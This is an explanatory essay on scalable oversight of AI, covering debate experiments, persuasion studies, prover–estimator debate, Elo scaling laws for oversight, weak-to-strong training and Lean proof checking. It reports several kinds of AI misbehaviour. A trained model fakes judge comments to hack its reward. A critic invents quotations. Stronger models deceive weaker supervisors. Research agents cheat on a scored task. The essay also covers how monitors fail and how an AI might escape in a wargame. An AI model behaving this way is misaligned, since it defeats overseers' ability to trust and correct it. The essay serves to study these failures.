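Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a different skill from producing them. The judge must also check what the critic says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test both conditions before relying on a debate.

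Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, even though the theory of debate depends on back-and-forth to narrow a dispute. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, so the experiment supports AI critics more than it supports debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used people as judges. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges, and each judged only once.

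Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues see this as evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, and the rise after debate is statistically significant. But random guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy, so a group that starts at 41.3% can improve a good deal just by abandoning its first impressions. The percentages fit 53 correct judgments out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. If those are the counts, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two about one time in four.

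Human judges got their best result when the researchers combined several judges' votes, giving some more weight than others, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, the researchers also asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy on that statement rose by about eight points, which Carro and colleagues describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not statistically significant.

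AI judges did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges to a panel did not help significantly. These results matter because people cannot judge every debate that training would require, and Irving and colleagues always expected models of human judgment to decide most of them.

### Using debate to train a model

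The experiments so far measured single debates between models that had finished training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as Irving and colleagues intended, to supply the reward in training. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary method, the judge alone decides whether an answer is correct. In debate, one model plays both Alice, who gives the answer, and Bob, who writes a critique of it before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

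Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments that posed as the judge's or a critic's, and by 30% of the way through training she was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

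Debate's peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the remaining gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability than on the two-point gain. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and they should stop training.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early trials without a limit, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will teach the critic to manipulate the judge unless some rule restrains it. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026)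 raised accuracy even though its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, Bob took to bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capital letters. Letting Alice reply brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics, and her accuracy nearly matched that under the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, early trials found no benefit from her reply. Rebuttals may therefore be worth their cost mainly when the judge cannot work out the answer alone, which would fit the finding of Elasky and colleagues. (How debate fares as the gap between judge and debaters widens is a question for the next section.)

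### When both sides are persuasive

AI systems have become very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with people who persuade professionally or competitively in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

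The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Go professionals seem to have gained more from Go programs, although they had years to study them.

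The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

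These conversations had one persuader each, and policy proposals have no answer key, so the study did not test debate. It does show the difficulty an unaided judge faces. An equally persuasive opponent would help the judge find the truth only if it could show that a particular claim is false in a way the judge can confirm. If the judge merely weighs the two sides' claims against each other, equal persuaders should roughly cancel out, leaving the judge no wiser. Khan and colleagues' debaters could settle disputes by pointing to the story, and there persuasive skill helped the judge. Bob's fabricated quotations worked on a judge who did not look back at Alice's solution.

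Limits on length seem sensible for the same reason. An AI with no length limit made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than any judge could follow up, compared with about 12 when it was held to human length. Requiring each side to defend one claim at a time should make it harder to win a debate by making many claims, though the experiments have not compared that rule directly with a word limit.

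### Concepts the judge does not have

Some AI outputs are hard to judge because they rest on ideas the judge has never encountered. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729, and the other, Bob, says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Because Alice has committed to where the first mistake is, she cannot keep retreating to earlier steps. The debate narrows until both accept several premises and disagree only about whether a conclusion follows from them. The judge may know none of the terms and still see that it does, just as anyone can accept that if all blickets are daxes and this is a blicket, it is a dax.

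Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. The procedure works best for reasoning that someone can check by its form, but most arguments about whether a drug is safe or a theory is promising can't be checked that way. If a system explained a new treatment by a biological process that no biologist had identified, a judge could confirm that the explanation was coherent and still not know whether the process was real.

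None of the experiments above shows how people would manage with such an artifact. A reader of QuALITY can understand the story, and Carro and colleagues' participants could have looked up whether supersonic airliners ever flew. The Flash Lite judge could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems by itself. We can learn something from these studies about judges who are short of time, facts or ability, but little about judges who lack the necessary concepts.

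### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when the judge understands every step. A dishonest debater may split a false claim into smaller ones so that nobody can find the error among them. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

Suppose x is the product of two very large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. No known method can find them in a reasonable time, and widely used encryption depends on that. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters know that she is wrong about at least one range, but Bob can only guess which one to challenge. If he guesses wrong, Alice's next claims are true and he loses.

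The prime-counting debate also divided numbers into ranges, but there Bob could always pick the right range because the theorem gave him unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In the present case, Bob could offer the test itself as a separate argument if the rules allowed it. More generally, a system may be confident that a long argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, just as a reviewer may distrust a program that passes every test.

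Irving and colleagues had noticed a related problem with simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose random events that are each plausible but together produce a very improbable outcome, leaving Bob no single bad step to point to.

One earlier remedy has the debater write out a complete argument that a person could check in full, instead of breaking the claim into parts. For a program, that means documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but only by producing the mass of material that debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

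### Prover–estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice, the *prover*, still divides a claim into smaller claims, but Bob, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the false one. He estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, and Alice must show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Bob estimates how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
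3. Bob gives a joint forecast for the subclaims, which includes how their truth or falsity goes together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

s × (outcome − p)

where p is Bob's probability, the outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether Bob's new forecast agrees with his previous one. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate supports her answer.

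In the example of the number x, suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten statements is false. Bob forecasts that one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each statement then has a 90% chance of being true, although the chance that all ten are true is zero. For simplicity, assume that a person can immediately check whichever statement Alice chooses. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. Alice doesn't know more than Bob about which statement is false, and she can't profit on average without knowing more.

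The same forecast causes trouble when Alice is honest. Suppose x is prime and all ten statements are true. If Bob insists that one of them is false, Alice can say "too low" about any of them and is certain to gain, but only 0.1. With a thousand statements she would gain only 0.001, so Bob could deny a true claim with almost no penalty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ·ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. A conclusion supported by a large majority of independent studies can have a lower ρ. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4.

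The main theorem guarantees that an honest prover with a stable argument can always earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. It also guarantees that an estimator exists that keeps a dishonest prover's average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn, even if her argument is unstable. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, which is safer than accepting false ones.

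The result also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim, and the person at the end to judge the last subclaim correctly. Its guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average, not for each question. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With five levels (d = 5), that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' description of Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's holds only when each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could carry out, because it uses the true answers at every step. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

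An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The July 2026 version corrects both the definition and the theorem. The researchers have not yet tried the protocol on language models.

Mathematical proofs fit the stability condition poorly because one false step can invalidate a proof of any length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a body of uncertain evidence.

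## How oversight success falls as the capability gap grows

Each debate experiment matched a few judges with a few debaters, so none shows how quickly a judge's success declines as the debaters get stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that decline across several kinds of oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game in which a usually more capable system, called the Houdini, tries to get past an overseer, called the Guard. Language models play both parts.

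### Ratings for overseers and for the systems they oversee

The researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, which predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the overseer and the system have equal ratings, the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the system's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer wins about 9% of the time, and every further 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten.

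Each model has one rating for its skill as an overseer in a particular game and another for its skill at evading oversight. The researchers work these out from matches between all pairs of models. For general ability they use each model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena. They expect skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases:

- Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game, and becoming slightly more capable doesn't help.
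- Above that minimum, skill rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability adds.
- Once a model has mastered the game, extra ability adds nothing.

They checked this on a counting game where two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who moves first can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. All three phases appeared, with some irregularities among the weaker models, and skill stopped rising once models found the winning strategy.

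### Success in four games

| Game | What the overseer must do | How skill changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden adversary among its members | Rose for both sides, faster for overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rose for judges, flat for debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Rose for both sides, faster for the models hiding flaws | 10.0% |
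| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Rose for overseers, roughly flat for the AI | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, but its estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing between the two debaters.

These success rates are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the widest gap in any match was 274 points. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a gap of 400 points, assuming no plateau in between. In a post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers say that success in their games falls to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The paper makes an exception for debate, where success levels off near 50%.

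The code game also shows that a rating can mix two abilities, in this case writing a flaw that works and hiding it. More capable models won more often because they more often produced a working flaw. Overseers were no less likely to notice a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. The overseers' early lead therefore came partly from their opponents' failure to produce working flaws, and they could lose it without any model becoming better at concealment.

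### Chains of overseers

People might avoid overseeing a much stronger system directly by using *nested oversight*. They oversee a system only somewhat more capable than themselves, and once they trust it, that system oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target system. Every step must succeed, because an untrustworthy overseer anywhere in the chain could approve whatever comes after it.

A chain of overseers can do worse than direct oversight, as a simple calculation that is not from the paper shows. Suppose the target is 400 points more capable than the human overseer, and the game is even, so that equally capable players each win half the time. Direct oversight succeeds 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. Adding one intermediate overseer splits the gap into two steps of 200 points. Each step succeeds about 24% of the time, so both succeed 0.24 × 0.24 of the time, or about 6%.

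Now suppose the task favours overseers by 400 points, because flaws are much easier to recognise than to hide. This advantage cancels the gap, and direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. In a chain of two steps, each overseer has a net lead of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time. Both succeed about 58% of the time, so the chain now does better than direct oversight.

| Overseer's advantage from the task | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
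|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

At a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the advantage exceeds about 174 points. The gains in the table are modest, but a chain can help far more when both the gap and the advantage are large. With a gap of 2,000 points and an advantage of 1,500, direct oversight succeeds 5% of the time and a chain of ten steps succeeds 99%. An advantage of 1,500 points means that an overseer loses to an equally capable opponent only about once in 5,600 contests. Some exact checks may be that reliable, but judgments about whether a drug is safe or a research plan is sound are unlikely to be.

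Engels and colleagues derive the general relation. For a gap of D points, an advantage of A points and n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

This version assumes that one point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. The paper defines A as the gap in general ability minus the gap in skill at the game. The researchers prove that a single step is best when the game is even or strongly favours the system. As the game increasingly favours overseers, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

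If the two slopes differ, the advantage changes along the chain. Overseers gain more from extra ability in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so later steps favour them more and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the models hiding flaws gain more, and two steps are best over a middle range of gaps but one step is best when the gap is wide. A chain also adds nothing once overseers reach the plateau where more ability doesn't make them better at the task.

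Even with the best number of steps, oversight at a 400-point gap would fail more than 85% of the time in three of the four games.

### When a method expires

If a system keeps improving while the people overseeing it do not, the gap will grow beyond 400 points, and a method that works today will eventually stop working. The Elo model gives a way to estimate when that will happen.

Suppose a human overseer now leads the system by L points at some task. The system gains v points of general ability a year, and each of those adds m points to its skill at getting past the overseer. If p is the lowest acceptable success rate, the method expires after

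t = (L − 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))) / (m × v) years

With the invented values L = 600, v = 100 and m = 1, the overseer succeeds 97% of the time today. Success drops below 90% after about 2.2 years, below 75% after 4.1 years and below 50% after 6 years. If m is 2, these drops happen in half the time. If m is 0, success stays at 97%.

Slopes therefore matter differently for people than for AI overseers. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks at which overseers gain a lot from extra ability and the systems they oversee gain little. People whose ability is fixed don't benefit from the overseer's slope, so only the system's slope affects how fast their lead shrinks. Debate does well on that measure because stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge, while Backdoor Code does badly.

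The required success rate matters as much as the speed of progress. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want core damage in nuclear reactors to occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. An overseer who is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 contests needs a lead of 1,600 Elo points.

Repetition shortens the time further. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing and a single failure is permanent, the chance of no failure falls to half after 69 rounds. For a system that submits a new version every week, that is about 16 months. This calculation follows the paper's formula for a "control half life" and assumes a constant failure rate. An open-ended system that grows more capable would probably reach the halfway point sooner.

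To estimate a real expiry date, researchers would have the same people judge systems of several strengths at the same task, then fit a line to the results. But the people's ability may change. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves improved somewhat, which would postpone the date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the date could come early. Tired or disengaged overseers approve fluent plans quickly, and training a system on those approvals can make the problem worse. People may also fail to use the ability they have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, since a company may skip reviews to save time or money.

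### Do the assumptions hold?

The forecasts rest on the idea that a model's general rating indicates how good an overseer it is. Engels and colleagues accept that Chatbot Arena scores, which depend on the answers people prefer, measure ability imperfectly. Later tests give more reason for doubt. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five AI supervisors that watched other agents at work and could intervene. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, shared the lead with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They prevented 27.5 and 29.1 points of damage after costs, respectively, at least six points more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain. But the two leaders also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint, roughly six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, and a general rating would not reveal that. *The Oversight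 Gap* (2026) found no link between general capability and how much nine models missed as monitors, though a sample that small could reveal only a strong link.

Ratings that don't carry over between tasks are a particular problem for novel artifacts. If someone measures how well mathematicians judge a system's proofs in number theory, and the system then starts producing proofs in a field it has invented, the earlier estimate of when oversight stops being reliable would be almost useless for the new field.

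The chain calculation also multiplies success rates as though each step were independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and warn that errors could compound or weaken along a real chain. In the example with a 400-point advantage, both overseers succeeded 76% of the time. If the human approves an intermediate overseer that is basically sound but has a few blind spots, and those lower its own success rate below about 66%, the chain does worse than the 50% of direct oversight. Intermediate overseers may well share such blind spots with the systems they judge, since language models often make the same mistakes.

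A chain of judges can also lose information when each one sees only the previous judge's output. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that later judges in such a chain cannot draw any distinction that the earlier output left out, so ten layers of review would not recover a fact missing from the first summary. The proof doesn't apply if a judge can inspect the artifact itself or run a test on it, which is a good reason to let every judge do so.

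The most serious problem is that the model treats a system as trustworthy once it has passed oversight, when the overseer may only have missed something. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger models deceived weaker supervisors, and did so more as the capability gap widened. Short capability steps should reduce that risk, but any deceptive system that passed would then be judging its successor. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report may be true, or it may be worded to prevent further questions, and every layer that passes it on has to take it on trust. If the agent must also keep a record of its reasons that anyone can check, people depend less on the honesty of the layers in between.

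Nested oversight may still work, but the calculated success rates are probably too optimistic for chains whose members resemble one another or can deceive, and the experiments so far don't show by how much.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Older research has examined whether a weak overseer can train a stronger system without being able to judge its best work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers.

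They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover none.

The student models nearly always beat their teachers. Burns and colleagues attribute this to what a large model has already learned from its general training. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the teacher only has to draw out that ability. They also tried a chain, training two intermediate-sized models in turn before the largest one.

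| Task | Gap recovered without a chain | Effect of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No improvement |

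The chain helped most in chess, where students had recovered less of the gap as it widened. It did not improve predictions of people's preferences, the task most like overseeing an assistant. Another technique rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers over the teacher's. This raised recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap, but no technique worked on every task.

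Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their test may be easier than the real problem. Large models have read a great deal of human writing and may learn to imitate human mistakes more readily than a small model's. That writing also included human-level work on tasks like those in the test, but nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a model to learn from.

Later results support the concern about unfamiliar material. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models learned well from weak supervision in mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered, but failed on problems about graphs. Llama models, which lacked comparable training, failed in all three areas. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that the supervising model also performs worse on unfamiliar data. A system that produces genuinely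 new artifacts would face both problems.

Other researchers tried relying less on the teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) got better results by ignoring labels likely to do harm. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) dropped all the teacher's labels and reported matching or exceeding the results of human supervision. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that such methods can learn a conspicuous feature of the data instead of truth. It concludes that earlier tests, which used idealised data, may have been too optimistic, and that these failures could go unnoticed without correct answers to compare against.

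In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two people had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The nine agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding.

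Both models in the experiment were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, and people overseeing a superhuman system would have no such server.

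Some agents cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. In a task that required judging whether code was correct, another ran the code. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" whose methods people can't verify. Checking the research meant to help weak overseers would then require stronger overseers.

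### Overseers that evolve with the system

One response to a system that outgrows a fixed overseer is to let the overseer improve too. Sheth and colleagues propose specialised AI overseers, possibly open-ended themselves, that evolve alongside the main system and focus on safety. They would learn to assess new kinds of artifacts and adjust how much uncertainty they tolerate as the search goes on. Monitors that use little compute would screen everything and pass worrying cases to more capable overseers. Other systems would simulate where the search might lead, so that people could intervene before it caused irreversible harm.

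In the Elo model, this could keep oversight from failing over time, because the AI overseer's chance of success stays the same if the overseer gains as much skill as the system does. Equal gains in general ability may not be enough, though. In a task like Backdoor Code, where the evading side gains more skill from each point of general ability, the overseer's general ability would have to rise faster than the system's to keep the same chance of success.

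People would still eventually lose the ability to check the overseer, since its capabilities are also outgrowing theirs, but they may be better off. They could give the overseer one narrow job, deny it access to the outside world and test it regularly on flaws they have already located. They should also keep control of how much uncertainty it accepts. An overseer that sets its own threshold might accept more risk simply because it has processed many strange artifacts.

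Sheth and colleagues offer the idea as a direction for research and report no experiments. The most important test here is whether oversight remains effective after a system has changed the way it improves itself, and the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists that test as future work. The survey recommends matched comparisons, in which the same overseer judges versions of the system from before and after the change. These comparisons would reveal a drop in the overseer's success, provided that people can still tell for themselves which of its verdicts are right.

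## The Navier–Stokes proof and its machine check

An overseer that evolves with the system it oversees is useful only if people can tell for themselves which of its verdicts are right. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because a small program can check every step of a proof, no matter how capable the system that wrote it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics.

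### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume.

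In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have a smooth solution for at least a short time, and a rougher kind of solution that lasts forever. He could not show that the smooth solution also lasts forever, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. If it does not, the speed grows without limit within a finite time, which is called a *blow-up*. No real fluid can do that, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

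The Clay institute's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. According to A and B, smooth solutions always last. According to C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force allow no solution that stays smooth forever. The two statements in each pair differ only in whether the fluid fills unbounded space or a space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In the claimed proof, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that narrows, stretches and spins ever faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

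Rearranging the first equation shows why this is hard:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and use this formula to find the force that produces it. Usually the force becomes infinite too, which proves nothing about the equations. OpenAI needed a flow for which the terms on the right of the formula become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force f stays smooth. The proof must also rule out a second flow that has the same start and force but never blows up.

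About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model less capable than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The written proof is 166 pages long.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He said that OpenAI began its own work only after hearing about theirs, and that it did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on the pair's sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) also quotes him as making no accusation, though. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their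 use of its products helped improve its models.

The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was technically correct. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans." In October, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age (2026) that it was unclear whether mathematicians would accept OpenAI's formal proofs, which by then included hundreds of others.

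OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved before that month. As of December 2026, the theorem has a good deal of informal acceptance but apparently no formal recognition. Buckmaster and Alpöge have claimed a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. They posted it on 20 November, and five days later nobody outside their team had reported checking it.

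### How Lean checks a proof

Few experts have time to judge all the solutions that language models generate, as a preprint that Stephan and Wang (2026) discussed on a forum for Lean users points out. Lean takes over part of that work in five steps:

1. Someone defines every term the theorem uses, such as "prime" or "smooth". Lean has a shared library, Mathlib, that already contains many standard definitions.
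2. Using those definitions, someone writes the theorem as an exact formal statement.
3. A person or an AI writes a proof in Lean. It doesn't matter how they found it or how many attempts failed.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from Lean's rules, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.
5. Lean lists the *axioms* the proof depends on, meaning the statements it assumes without proof.

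de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the trusted kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it with other programs. A bug in the rest of Lean should therefore not let a false proof through.

Most proofs in Lean use at most three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has one. The third makes two objects equal once a definition has declared them equivalent. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formal proof that the rougher solutions exist, depends only on these three. An extra axiom would be a warning sign, since it could assume the theorem. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", but the gap appears in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

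Rute (2025) mentions three ways a claimed solution can fail: the code does not compile, it changes the theorem's statement, or it assumes unwanted axioms. In a discussion between Buzzard and Kontorovich (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, recalled dismissing an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes on the first day, when its author posted code that did not compile.

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing formal proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166 pages, or 800 hours a page, 20 times his figure for an undergraduate textbook. The 17 hours OpenAI reports are elapsed time, not labour or cost, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the saving is clearly very large.

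### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People often describe a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose a translator misses the word "only":

```
def PrimeNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop := 1 ∣ n ∧ n ∣ n

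theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : 2 ∣ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, PrimeNumber p ∧ PrimeNumber q ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨n, 0, ⟨one_dvd n, dvd_refl n⟩, ⟨one_dvd 0, dvd_refl 0⟩, rfl⟩
```

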